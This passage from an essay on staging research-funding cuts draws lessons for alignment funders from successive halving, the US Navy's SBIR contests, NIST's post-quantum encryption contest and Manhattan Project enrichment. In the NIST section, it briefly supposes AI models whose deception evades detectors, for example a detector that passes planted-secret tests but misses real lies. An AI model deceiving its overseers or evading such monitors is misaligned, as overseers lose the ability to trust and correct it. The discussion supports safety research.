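With eight teams and £24m, the funder runs three rounds of £8m. Eight teams get £1m each, then four get £2m each, then two get £4m each. The winner receives £7m in total, compared with £3m if the funder had split the money equally. The £20m programme described earlier is similar, although it spends more in its later stages and finishes with three teams.

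The method reliably picks the right team if no cut comes too early. Suppose two teams will eventually score 80 and 60. Once each team's current score is guaranteed to be less than 10 points from its final one, their order can't change, and dropping the lower one is safe. In general, a cut is safe once each team's score is certain to move by less than half the gap between the final scores.

In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving was often many times faster than giving every option the same resources. With 100 candidate settings for one kind of classifier, it reached the same low error more than ten times faster. But the theoretical advantage depends on having many options. If the final values of n options are evenly spaced, the bounds on the necessary budget are in the ratio of about 4n log₂ n for halving to n² for equal funding. That ratio is roughly 2,800 to 10,000 for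 100 options, but 160 to 100 for ten. A funder with ten teams therefore can't expect savings based on these bounds, though halving may still do better than its bound.

The analysis also assumes that an option's results don't depend on how the algorithm chooses. This holds for training settings, but researchers might behave differently if they know a cut is coming.

### Slow starters

Even without that problem, successive halving can discard the best option. Here are four invented teams, scored on the same test of how well they detect deception:

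| Team | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 52 |
| C | 25 | 48 | 75 |
| D | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Halving keeps teams A and B at six months and only A at twelve, and A finishes with a score of 55. Team C, which spent its first months building tools, is cut at six months. It would have passed B within the first year and A during the second, and finished at 75. If each team costs £1m per half-year, the halving programme costs £8m. Keeping three teams at six months and then running two to the end costs £11m, and team C wins.

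Jamieson and Talwalkar show that if nobody knows how quickly results settle down, no amount of observation can prove that a lagging option won't eventually win, so cutting it always carries some risk.

Progress curves cross in practice, though how often depends on what is being compared. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves showing how the error of different machine-learning algorithms changes with the amount of training data. About 14% of the curves were irregular, meaning that more data sometimes made the algorithm worse, or that improvement came in a late jump instead of with the usual diminishing returns. Successive halving nearly always picked the best or second-best of five algorithms whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often with five whose curves crossed a lot.

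A cut can come very early if candidates that trail at first rarely overtake the leaders. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) argues for discarding neural-network settings after a single pass through the training data, but acknowledges that this can't work well in general if learning curves often cross. Research projects probably change rank more often than training runs do, because a team may spend months on theory or software before it has any result to score.

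One remedy is to consider each team's rate of progress as well as its latest score. As *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out, successive halving uses only the latest result. There was no trend to see at six months, but at twelve months a human judge could see that team C had gained 23 points in half a year and team A only 10.

Keeping more survivors may be a better remedy. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) simulated halving on sets of 256 training runs of models that predict clicks on advertisements. With 32 or more finalists, the best run was among them in all 100 trials. The paper also tested ranking runs by a forecast of their final performance. The forecasts worked fairly well but needed completed runs to learn from, and keeping extra finalists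 was a better use of the same computing power. Alignment funders have few completed programmes to learn from, so their forecasts would probably be worse.

*Hyperband* (2016) hedges against not knowing how early it is safe to cut. It runs successive halving several times, with many options and early cuts in some runs and fewer options and later cuts in others. A funder could similarly put part of its budget into teams that face no gate in the first year.

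### When to cut

Waiting gives the judges better evidence, but the funder has to keep paying the teams it will later drop. Suppose ten teams each cost £0.5m per half-year, and the funder will keep one. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that gate reliability is 0.3 after 6 months, 0.5 after 12 and 0.7 after 24. The table gives the expected gain over funding a single team chosen at random, after subtracting the cost of the nine extra teams.

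| Value of one standard deviation | Cut at 6 months | Cut at 12 months | Cut at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | £0.1m | −£1.3m | −£7.2m |
| £20m | £4.7m | £6.4m | £3.5m |
| £50m | £18.6m | £29.5m | £35.9m |

In the middle row, each extra 0.1 of reliability is worth about £3.1m. Keeping nine extra teams for another six months costs £4.5m, so delaying the cut is worthwhile only if it raises reliability by at least about 0.15. The funder can reduce that cost by dropping only the clearly weak teams at first.

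Cutting teams early is best when early results predict final ones, or when the teams differ too little in value to justify keeping them all. A shortage of researchers also favours cutting early.

Cutting late is best when teams that are behind often overtake those ahead and the best result would be far more valuable than the others. Both seem likely in alignment. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes continuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible, so the timing of the cut depends on the evidence rather than a fixed date. Nelson's memorandum *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* says it may even be good strategy to develop several systems completely and choose between them only when it is time to order production.

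If reliability stays near zero until the work is finished, a funder who wants only one result should fund fewer teams from the start. But alignment methods can often be used together. For example, a company could use one team's test for deception alongside another team's training method. When the second and third best results are still useful, the funder may do best to keep every team.

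## The US Navy's small-business contests

For decades the US Navy has paid rival firms to research the same product, then dropped some of them at each stage. An economist has used the Navy's detailed contract records to estimate the cost of those cuts. The contests are part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. Through SBIR, federal agencies with large budgets for outside research must spend about 3% of that money on firms with fewer than 500 employees. Cohen, Feldman and Stern write in Issues in Science and Technology that Congress let the programme lapse for more than six months, then renewed it in April 2026 until September 2031.

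### How a contest works

Each contest starts with a request for a fairly specific technology, usually from the office in charge of a weapons programme and its main contractor. In Phase I, firms spend 6 to 12 months using simple experiments and simulations to check whether their ideas are feasible. According to War on the Rocks (2025), this phase is meant to reduce uncertainty before the government commits significant money. In Phase II, firms build and test prototypes, typically over about two years. In Phase III, the Navy buys the product from at most one firm.

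Bhattacharya (2020), in *Understanding the Incentives for Small Businesses to Participate in the Acquisition Process*, gives figures for 2,875 Navy contests from 2000 to 2012:

| Phase | Usual contract | Firms taking part |
|---|---|---|
| I: feasibility | $70,000–$80,000 | Two or three in 75% of contests |
| II: prototype | $803,000 on average | One in 61% of contests, none in 17% |
| III: delivery | $8.77m on average | One in about 9% of contests, otherwise none |

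About 40% of Phase I firms go on to Phase II. In nearly four out of five contests, at most one firm reaches Phase II, so the competition ends before anyone builds a prototype.

### Working backwards from the contracts

The Navy has always run the programme in much the same way, so these records can't show directly what would happen if it kept more firms. *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests* (Bhattacharya, 2021) therefore uses a structural model, which is a set of equations for how the firms and the Navy make decisions. The paper fits these equations to the real contracts, then uses them to simulate contests that the Navy never held.

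In the model, each firm first decides how much effort to put into Phase I. More effort makes it more likely to find a workable idea, which has some value v to the Navy. The Navy sees these values and admits the best firms to Phase II, up to a limit. Each of those firms then decides how much to spend on research, and spending more tends to lower c, the cost of delivering the product. The Navy buys from the firm with the largest surplus, v − c, as long as this is positive, and pays

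c + η × (v − c − s),

where s is the surplus that the best rival offers, or zero if no rival has anything worth buying. The firm's share of the surplus it adds is η. Suppose a product is worth $12m to the Navy and costs $8m to deliver, and η is one half. With no rival, the Navy pays $10m. If a rival offers a surplus of $1m, it pays $9.5m.

Bhattacharya can see the number of firms and the size of the contracts, but not v, c or η. To recover them, Bhattacharya first assumes that firms with more valuable ideas spend more on Phase II research, so a larger Phase II contract indicates a higher v. The Navy never pays more than a product is worth, and its payment approaches v as the delivery cost approaches v. Bhattacharya can therefore infer v from the largest Phase III payment among firms with similar Phase II contracts and no rivals, and c from the smaller payments once η is known. To find η,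 Bhattacharya assumes that firms keep spending on research until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected profit. Firms would spend less than they do if they kept only a small share of the surplus.

All this assumes that the Phase II contract equals what the firm would have chosen to spend. Krasnokutskaya (2017), responding to an earlier version of the model in *Discussion of R&D Contests*, objected that a firm might spend more than its award if the invention had other uses. A survey cited in the *Supplement* to Bhattacharya (2021) offers some evidence for this. In it, 34% of firms said they had added their own money, though usually much less than the Phase II contract. The model did predict Phase I research costs close to the actual contract amounts, which Bhattacharya hadn't used to fit it.

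### What Phase I leaves unresolved

The model's main finding is that the outcome of Phase II is far more uncertain than the outcome of Phase I. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Bhattacharya 2017), the average idea in a contest with two entrants was worth about $12m to the Navy, and 95% of ideas fell within a range only $1.4m wide. But a firm in Phase II had only about a 7% chance of getting its delivery cost below the value of its product. The Navy was choosing between firms whose ideas looked about equally good, and which ones succeeded depended on what happened later.

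The other main finding is that firms capture about half the surplus they generate, which gives them a fairly strong reason to do the research.

### Simulated changes to the contests

Social surplus here means the value of the product minus the cost of delivering it and all the research costs, including those of the losing firms. Bhattacharya's summary for Microeconomic Insights gives the effect of four changes:

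| Change | Effect on social surplus |
|---|---|
| Give firms 61% of the surplus | +11% |
| Merge Phases I and II | +23% |
| Admit more firms to the later phases | +25% |
| Make firms share Phase I breakthroughs with all their rivals | +47% |

The best possible design would almost double the surplus, but the government would have to give firms all of it and charge them possibly large entry fees.

The result about admitting more firms bears most directly on staged downselection. The supplement allows a closer look at contests with four entrants. Compared with a contest that has only one firm throughout, social surplus is higher by:

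| Most firms allowed into Phase II | Gain over a single firm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 191% |
| 3 | 251% |
| 4 | 265% |

Raising the limit from two firms to four increases surplus by 25%, the figure given in the summary. Most of that gain comes from the third firm. With a limit of four, a firm still needs a workable idea to continue, but it no longer has to outrank other firms. This is much closer to the milestone payments that AISI and UKRI already use than to a competitive gate.

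Extra firms help so much because success in Phase II is rare. If each firm has an independent 7% chance, two firms have about a 14% chance of producing at least one success, and four have about 25%. Each firm adds nearly its full 7 percentage points because two firms seldom succeed in the same contest. That also means adding rivals barely reduces each firm's effort. In the four-firm case, the extra attempts in Phase II add 309 percentage points to the gain and the change in Phase II effort subtracts only 13, so the discouragement that contest theory warns about seems to matter little here.

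If the phases were merged, a firm that found a workable idea would go straight to the prototype without learning how many rivals remained. Merging them would also remove the limit on Phase II, which probably accounts for most of the 23%.

### Sharing between rivals

Under forced sharing, the Navy takes the best idea from Phase I and gives it to every firm in Phase II, including firms whose own ideas failed. The firms then work separately on delivering it cheaply. The Navy gets several attempts at the best idea, and no place in Phase II goes unused.

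But firms have less reason to find a good idea if they can use a rival's for free. In the 2017 version, compulsory sharing reduced the social surplus from a two-firm contest from $54,000 to $4,000. When the Navy also paid for breakthroughs, at an average of $62,000, surplus rose to $93,000. With four entrants and two places in Phase II, sharing helped even without a payment.

That last gain was only about 10%, though, compared with 47% in the published results. The estimated gain in surplus from letting all four firms continue instead of two fell from roughly 100% in 2017 to 25% in the published model. The advice about the firms' share of the surplus also reversed. In 2017 Bhattacharya thought firms kept 73% and that 50–60% would be better for society. The published estimate is that they keep about half and should get 61%.

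The percentages move so much partly because they are measured against a small base. With four entrants and a limit of two, social surplus in the published model is $189,000 per contest, so a 47% gain would be about $89,000, roughly the size of one Phase I contract. In both versions, keeping more firms helps, and sharing helps in larger contests, but the exact sizes of these effects are not reliable.

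### Why the buyer wants the opposite

The Defense Department would benefit most from giving firms only 34% of the surplus and cutting competition by about half. It would also keep the phases separate and pay firms too little for them to share willingly.

This is because the department pays for every firm's research but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose one more firm costs $100,000 and adds $150,000 to the expected surplus before research costs. Society gains $50,000, but if the department keeps half the benefit, it gets back only $75,000 and loses $25,000. In the 2017 version, letting all four firms into Phase II instead of two doubled society's gain but increased the department's loss from $238,000 to $361,000 per contest.

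An alignment funder that cares about the public benefit should count the whole benefit of a method that makes AI systems safer, whoever receives it. It therefore has no reason to copy the Defense Department here. The socially best design is more relevant, and it keeps more teams in the contest for longer than the Navy does.

But social surplus counts a dollar of research spending as a cost of one dollar. A funder with a fixed budget gives up its next-best project to pay for an extra team, and that project may be worth much more than it costs. The Navy also had many firms to choose from, with an average of about nine offers for each Phase I contest. Alignment researchers are in shorter supply, so an extra team may take them away from work worth more than the team's award.

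### Small awards and large ones at the Energy Department

The Department of Energy runs its own SBIR programme, in which firms compete for a first grant of $150,000 and the winners can apply for a second of $1m, according to slides Howell presented to the National Academies. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's rankings of applicants from 1995 to 2013 to compare firms just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the money, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

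The small first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and increased its patenting and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Howell concluded that the grant probably didn't work by certifying the firm's quality to investors. It more likely helped by paying for early technical work that the firm couldn't otherwise afford.

The second grant was more than six times as large, but its only measurable effect was a small increase in patents weighted by citations. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant. The firms that did apply tended to be less promising. This adverse selection may explain part of the weak result.

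Losing teams between stages is a problem for any programme that puts most of its money into later stages, as the £20m example does. The judges can only choose from the teams that stay, and the strongest alignment teams have the best alternatives. The Navy seems to lose few firms this way, and the supplement suggests this is because only firms that took part in the earlier phases can win the Phase III contract. A large final award restricted to participants might help an alignment programme keep its strongest teams.

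Larger alignment grants might still be useful despite the Energy Department result. A successful energy firm can raise private money for its next stage, and then a second government grant adds little. Some alignment work has no obvious commercial buyer, so a team with a promising early result may depend on the funder for the expensive tests that come next.

### What differs in alignment research

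The Navy finds out whether a sonar component meets its specification at an acceptable price before it signs a delivery contract. Keeping four firms in the contest is better than keeping one only if the buyer can recognise which attempt worked. If the firms were developing methods for detecting deception in highly capable models, the funder might still be unsure which ones worked when the programme ended.

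Some parts of the military have tried setting less specific topics. According to the Cato Institute, the Air Force began experimenting with open topics in 2018, partly to find ideas it might not yet know it needed. Much alignment research is more like these open topics, and in both cases it is hard to rank teams that work on different problems.

Uncertain judging makes an early cut to one team harder to justify, however. In Bhattacharya's model, the Navy sees the value of every Phase I idea perfectly, and cutting to one firm still does harm because so much can go wrong afterwards. Alignment judges would know less about the value of each idea at the first gate and would probably face at least as much uncertainty after it.

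The model also leaves out much of what losing teams contribute. Krasnokutskaya pointed out that their ideas can lead to publications and patents that help later research. Cohen, Feldman and Stern report that the National Academies found a similar effect at the Energy Department, where each patent from an SBIR firm led to about three more from other firms and inventors. Bhattacharya later estimated that benefits outside the Navy contracts could be worth up to half the surplus the programme generates. In alignment, the losers' results may well be worth more than that, because other researchers can learn which methods to avoid.

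An alignment funder would need to change forced sharing before using it. In the simulations, every firm drops its own idea and develops the leading one. This does little harm in the Navy's case, because the ideas are almost equally valuable and the Navy can tell which is best. If alignment judges picked the wrong idea after six months, the same rule would have every team developing an idea that fails. A funder could instead pay teams for what they publish before each gate and let the others decide what to use. The payment matters most when only two or three teams are competing, because free sharing did the most damage in contests of that size.

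## The public contest for quantum-resistant encryption

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's encryption standards, has used staged cuts to choose new schemes. Its judges could not test encryption as conclusively as the Navy can test a sonar component before buying it, because a scheme that resists every known attack may fall to one invented later. Judges of alignment research would have much the same difficulty.

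Much of today's encryption relies on problems, like factoring large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large enough quantum computer could. NIST therefore wanted replacements for key-establishment schemes, which let two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection, and for digital signatures, which show that a message came from its supposed sender. Without secure signatures, someone with a quantum computer could impersonate people on WhatsApp or send out malicious software updates, according to IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*.

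### From 82 submissions to five selections

NIST called for submissions in December 2016. The counts below come from two of its reports, *Status Report on the Third Round* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) and *Status Report on the Fourth Round* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
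| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 15 (7 finalists, 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | First selections; fourth round begins | 4 selected, 4 still competing |
| March 2025 | Last selection | 1 more selected |

In 2022 NIST selected Kyber for key establishment and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It published final standards for Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ in August 2024, more than seven and a half years after the call. In March 2025 it added HQC as a second key-establishment scheme. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* gave 2027 as the expected date for the final HQC standard.

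### How NIST judged the candidates

NIST posted every accepted submission online in full, and anyone could try to break it. Before each cut, NIST considered the published attacks and its own staff's analysis. Security counted most, followed by speed and the size of keys and messages, then qualities such as simplicity and freedom from patents. NIST also wanted its final selections to be based on different kinds of mathematics.

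Teams could make small repairs between rounds but couldn't redesign their schemes. They could also merge. Classic McEliece, a key-establishment scheme that reached the fourth round, combined two second-round submissions. An alignment funder could likewise let two teams with overlapping methods merge between rounds instead of cutting one.

Nobody can prove outright that a scheme of this kind is secure. A team can often prove that breaking its scheme would require solving some mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard enough. Some of these problems are known to be at least as hard as a large class of famously difficult ones, but only in the worst case, and the versions that an encryption scheme uses may be much easier.

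A break, on the other hand, is decisive and easy to check. If an attacker publishes a program that recovers secret keys, other people can run it. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted such an attack on the key-establishment scheme SIKE on 30 July 2022. By the following week, *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described a version by the security company NCC Group.

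NIST had less evidence to guide its choice between candidates that nobody had broken. Kyber, NTRU and Saber were all based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST was confident in the security of all three and thought that most applications could use any of them. It chose Kyber partly for its speed and partly because it found Kyber's mathematical assumption "marginally more convincing". NIST said it might switch to NTRU if it couldn't complete agreements with patent owners by the end of 2022. Choosing the wrong candidate would have done little harm, because the runners-up were also good.

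NIST also asked researchers to study side-channel attacks, in which someone works out a key from physical clues such as how long a device takes to compute. It hoped the results would help separate the finalists. Researchers wrote many papers in response, but the differences between the finalists turned out to be small. A funder that adds a criterion to a gate may similarly create a lot of work without learning which team is better.

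NIST chose HQC over another scheme, BIKE, because the analysis of HQC was more mature. BIKE's messages were about a third the size of HQC's, though it took several times longer to generate keys and decrypt. Both schemes occasionally fail to decrypt a message, and an attacker can exploit these failures if they happen too often. Estimates of HQC's failure rate had stayed stable, but some of BIKE's had proved wrong, and researchers exploited one such error as late as the fourth round. BIKE's team had a promising repair, but it did not change NIST's decision.

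### Two late failures

Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005. Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, writes that researchers attacked it and its predecessors for some years, but progress seemed to level off after 2008. Rainbow's entry into the NIST contest revived their interest. During the second round, new analysis led its designers to strengthen it slightly. Early in the third round, Beullens found attacks that cut the work needed to break its weakest version by a factor of about a million. The designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements.

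In February 2022 Beullens published a much better attack. Rainbow's public key is a set of quadratic equations, and its secret key includes a hidden set of solutions that make every equation equal zero. The attacker picks a random starting point, which has about a one-in-15 chance of making one of these solutions easy to find. Each try takes about three and a half hours on a laptop, so the average attack takes 53 hours. With one hidden solution, the attacker can remove the scheme's outer layer, and what remains is too small to be secure.

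The 53-hour figure is for the weakest version from the second round. Beullens estimated that breaking the strengthened third-round version would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on one laptop. The strongest versions were still far too hard to break in practice, but NIST had lost confidence in Rainbow and dropped it.

SIKE was broken even faster. Its security rested on the difficulty of finding certain maps, called isogenies, between elliptic curves. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022) cites a 2021 paper by Craig Costello that argued for SIKE by pointing to "a decade" of work on this problem. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round, calling it an attractive candidate because of its small keys and messages. Castryck and Decru posted their attack 25 days later.

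In SIKE, each side's secret is a map from one curve to another. The public key reveals the second curve and where the map sends certain points. Cryptographers had long worried about those extra points. NIST's staff noted in their July report that attacks using them had weakened some variants but had not affected SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to check guesses about the secret key against the points. An attacker can therefore guess the key one or two digits at a time, keeping each guess that passes the check.

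Two days after the attack appeared, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wrote in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) that the program broke the weakest version of SIKE in less than an hour and the strongest in about 20 hours, using a single processor core. Both SIKE and Rainbow were broken without a quantum computer.

A third candidate, the signature scheme GeMSS, also failed under attack during the third round. So of the 15 schemes that had survived more than two and a half years of public scrutiny by July 2020, three had failed by August 2022. Rainbow lasted over four years in the contest and SIKE more than four and a half. Both would have passed the six-month and 18-month gates in the £20m alignment programme described earlier.

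### If NIST had chosen one round earlier

In July 2020 Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. The other two, Dilithium and Falcon, were based on lattices, and NIST intended to pick at most one of them. If NIST had made its final selections then, Rainbow would have been the obvious second choice, especially for uses that need short signatures.

The damage might have been limited. NIST took about two years to turn its 2022 selections into standards. On the same schedule, a Rainbow standard would have been due in mid-2022, a few months after the laptop attack. NIST could have withdrawn Rainbow, though companies that had started building it into their products would have lost that work. The damage could have been worse if closing the contest had also made researchers less interested in attacking Rainbow, because they might then have broken it only after the standard was in use.

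For SIKE, the equivalent mistake would have been to choose all the backup schemes in July 2022 instead of holding a fourth round. NIST might well have chosen SIKE, and would then have had to reverse its decision within a month.

### Why NIST kept alternates

At the start of the third round, NIST divided the candidates into seven finalists, which it thought most likely to be ready soon, and eight alternates. Some alternates were slower but seemed very secure, while others needed more analysis. NIST kept several partly because they relied on different mathematics from the leading candidates, so that a single mathematical discovery would not leave it without a usable standard.

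Two of the five schemes that NIST eventually selected, SPHINCS+ and HQC, had been alternates. If NIST had kept only its seven finalists in 2020, it would have lost both. SPHINCS+ is much larger and slower than the lattice signatures, Dilithium and Falcon. But it relies only on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint, so it would probably survive a discovery that broke both lattice schemes.

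The lattice schemes turned out to share weaknesses. During the third round, improvements to one type of attack lowered the estimated security of Kyber, Saber and Dilithium at once. The reductions were small, but a larger one could have damaged all three. In the earlier model of teams that think alike, these schemes have a high correlation r, and better judging can't remove the risk they share.

NIST was also strict about what counted as different. NTRU Prime, another lattice scheme, used an unusual algebraic structure that its designers believed would protect it from attacks on its rivals. NIST found the evidence for this unconvincing. It also thought that an unexpected break of any similar lattice scheme would reduce confidence in all of them, including NTRU Prime, so it dropped the scheme. An alignment funder could ask whether two apparently different methods, such as a simple probe and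 a more elaborate one, would fail for the same reason.

Adding variety can also mean adding weaker schemes. Three of the eight non-lattice schemes in the third round suffered fatal attacks during that round or in the month after it, while none of the seven lattice schemes did. With so few schemes this may be chance, but less familiar mathematics has often had less scrutiny. A funder that keeps unusual approaches as insurance should expect many of them to fail, and may need to keep more than one.

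### The second signature contest

Because two of its three chosen signature schemes relied on lattices, NIST opened a separate contest for more signature schemes, with submissions due by June 2023. A NIST presentation, PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), lists 40 candidates in the first round and 14 in the second. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) reported in May that nine would advance to the third. According to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), that round should last about two years.

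Only one of the nine, HAWK, is based on lattices, and according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) even HAWK relies on different assumptions from Dilithium and Falcon. NIST's May report warned that researchers still needed to understand HAWK's fairly new assumptions more fully.

Four of the nine are relatives of Rainbow. One is UOV, the older, simpler scheme that Rainbow was built on, which the Rainbow attack didn't break. A fifth candidate, SQIsign, uses isogenies, as SIKE did, but the SIKE attack doesn't work on isogeny schemes that keep the extra points private. NIST has therefore treated the failures as evidence about particular designs more than about whole families. But it has become more cautious, and says it is unlikely to standardise any of Rainbow's relatives without another round.

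An alignment funder that cuts a team after its method fails should probably be equally careful about abandoning the general approach, because one badly designed probe doesn't show that probes can't work.

### What carries over to alignment

Encryption and alignment researchers both have to prepare for an adversary that doesn't exist yet. For NIST it is someone with a large quantum computer, and for alignment it is an AI system more capable than today's. In both fields, surviving attacks is much weaker evidence that a method is secure than a successful attack is that it's insecure, because the right attack may not have occurred to anyone.

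How much survival is worth depends on how many of the possible flaws today's attackers could find. Suppose a share p of methods have a fatal flaw, and attackers who haven't yet found it miss it again each year with probability q. After a method has survived for t years, the chance that it is flawed is

p × qᵗ / (p × qᵗ + 1 − p).

The second column of the table uses invented values of p = 30% and q = 75%. The third assumes that half the flaws appear only in more capable models, so nobody can find them yet.

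| Years survived | Chance of a flaw if attackers can find all flaws | Chance of a flaw if half are hidden until later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 4 | 12% | 22% |
| No limit | 0% | 18% |

Encryption is closer to the second column. A scheme stays the same while computers improve, and mathematicians can work out on paper how a quantum computer would attack it, though they may miss the best attack. In alignment, the system being controlled also changes. A test for deception might withstand every attack on a 2026 model but fail on a 2028 model that represents its plans differently. Even the third column may be optimistic, because nobody knows what share of the important flaws researchers can find using today's models.

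Alignment researchers also have no agreed definition of a break. NIST formally defined security and set five levels of strength. At the lowest level, the best attack must take more computing resources than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. Experts still disagreed about how to account for the memory an attack uses, though such disagreements matter less once an attacker has the secret key.

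Suppose a team builds a deception detector, and an attacker finds a kind of question on which it misses one lie in 50. The attacker might call that a break, while the team calls it an acceptable error rate. Whether it should count as a break depends on how often the question would come up, how much harm the lie could do, and whether other safeguards would catch it. A funder could set a threshold before the work starts, perhaps using models with known, planted secrets. The detector might still pass that test and fail on deception that nobody planted.

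NIST's candidates were completely public, and Beullens needed only a laptop to break the weakest version of Rainbow. But the most capable AI models belong to companies, and outsiders may be unable to inspect the models' internal activity or retrain them. An alignment contest that relied on public attacks would produce evidence mostly about smaller, open models unless the companies took part.

Public attack partly solves the problem, raised earlier, that rivals in a contest have a reason to hide what they learn. In NIST's contest, teams had to publish their designs to take part, and researchers who found a flaw in someone else's scheme had good reason to publish it. Alignment teams at a gate could also earn credit for showing where rival methods fail. This works best if independent judges can reproduce the failure, since a team competing for the same money also has a reason to exaggerate.

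### NIST didn't pay the teams

NIST's contest offers good evidence about judging but very little about funding, because NIST didn't fund the teams. Universities, companies and research foundations paid for most of the work. Beullens, for example, was at IBM Research and held a fellowship from the Research Foundation Flanders. Researchers whose schemes NIST rejected kept their jobs and could publish what they had learned.

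This made it cheap for NIST to keep many candidates. Giving each of the 69 first-round teams £500,000, as in the £20m programme, would have cost £34.5m before the first cut. Keeping eight alternates for another two years would also have been expensive. A funder that pays its teams can't keep as many candidates for as long as NIST did unless it has a much larger budget or makes much smaller awards.

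The £20m programme could still pay for attacks by setting aside £2m for 40 rewards of £50,000 for outsiders who showed that a funded method failed. Microsoft did something similar on a small scale when it offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a reduced version of SIKE. Castryck and Decru's program solved that challenge in less than five minutes.

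## Uranium enrichment and NASA's crew capsules

In the Manhattan Project and in NASA's commercial crew programme, officials ranked rival approaches to the same goal, and later events overturned the ranking. In both cases, a low-ranked approach had stayed in development and turned out to be needed. People are more likely to retell stories about rankings that failed than about ones that held, so these cases can't show how often early rankings go wrong. But the records are good enough to show why these two rankings failed and roughly how much it cost to keep the low-ranked approaches going.

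### The routes to bomb material in 1942

The Manhattan Project, the US effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and every method relies on that small difference in weight.

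| Route | How it works | Who led the work |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | A magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more tightly | Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster | Harold Urey, Columbia |
| Gas centrifuge | A fast-spinning cylinder throws heavier molecules towards its wall | Jesse Beams, Virginia |
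| Liquid thermal diffusion | In a narrow gap between a hot wall and a cold one, lighter molecules collect on the hot side and rise | Philip Abelson, US Navy |
| Pile | A nuclear reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium | Arthur Compton, Chicago |

In May 1942 the committee in charge of the early work considered all of these except thermal diffusion and recommended pursuing every one as fast as possible. According to F. G. Gosling, who wrote the Energy Department's official history of the project, the committee was unwilling to abandon any method because it couldn't identify a clear front-runner. Money was readily available, and the outcome of the war might depend on the result. Nelson later recommended parallel projects in much the same circumstances.

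### Why the centrifuge lost

The centrifuge fell behind within six months. Westinghouse was building the machines, and its model vibrated so badly that parts kept failing. Engineers also couldn't make a gas-tight, corrosion-resistant seal, and motors, shafts and bearings broke at the necessary speeds. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, James Conant, a senior scientific administrator on the project, had concluded by late October that the centrifuge would probably be dropped.

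On 12 November 1942, a policy committee took the advice of Conant and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and decided to build full-scale plants for the electromagnetic method, gaseous diffusion and the pile without building pilot plants first. Gaseous diffusion got a lower priority than the other two.

Atomic Archive describes the centrifuge project as cancelled that day, but a more detailed Department of Energy account says the committee allowed limited research to continue. Engineers ran two model centrifuges at a pilot plant, and Groves did not end the work until January 1944. By then the machines had improved a lot. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, which draws on army documents, found that a full-scale prototype had run at close to production speed, that pilot units had enriched uranium nearly as well as theory predicted, and that plans for production plants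 existed.

Centrifuges eventually became the standard way to enrich uranium. In the 1950s a team in the Soviet Union that included the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed a much simpler machine. Its rotor spins in a vacuum on a needle-like bearing, while a magnet steadies the top without touching it. Gas enters and leaves through a fixed tube, so the machine needs no gas-tight seal around a spinning shaft. This design solved most of the problems that had defeated Westinghouse. A modern centrifuge plant uses only a few per cent of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same amount of enrichment, and the last US gaseous diffusion plant closed in 2013.

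In November 1942, the committee compared three enrichment methods and ranked the electromagnetic method first, gaseous diffusion second and the centrifuge last. In the long run, the centrifuge was the cheapest to operate and the electromagnetic method the most expensive. The US shut down most of its electromagnetic plant soon after the war and relied on gaseous diffusion for decades.

### Whether dropping it was a mistake

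The committee chose well, though, given that it wanted a bomb before the war ended rather than the cheapest method for the next 70 years. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in time for August 1945.

The centrifuge method had probably fallen too far behind for a plant to be ready in time, though Reed's findings suggest that it was closer to working than people usually assume. Groves ended the work 19 months before the end of the war. One machine enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant would have needed thousands running almost without a break, and Westinghouse had trouble keeping a few running. The Soviet Union didn't use centrifuges on an industrial scale until around 1960.

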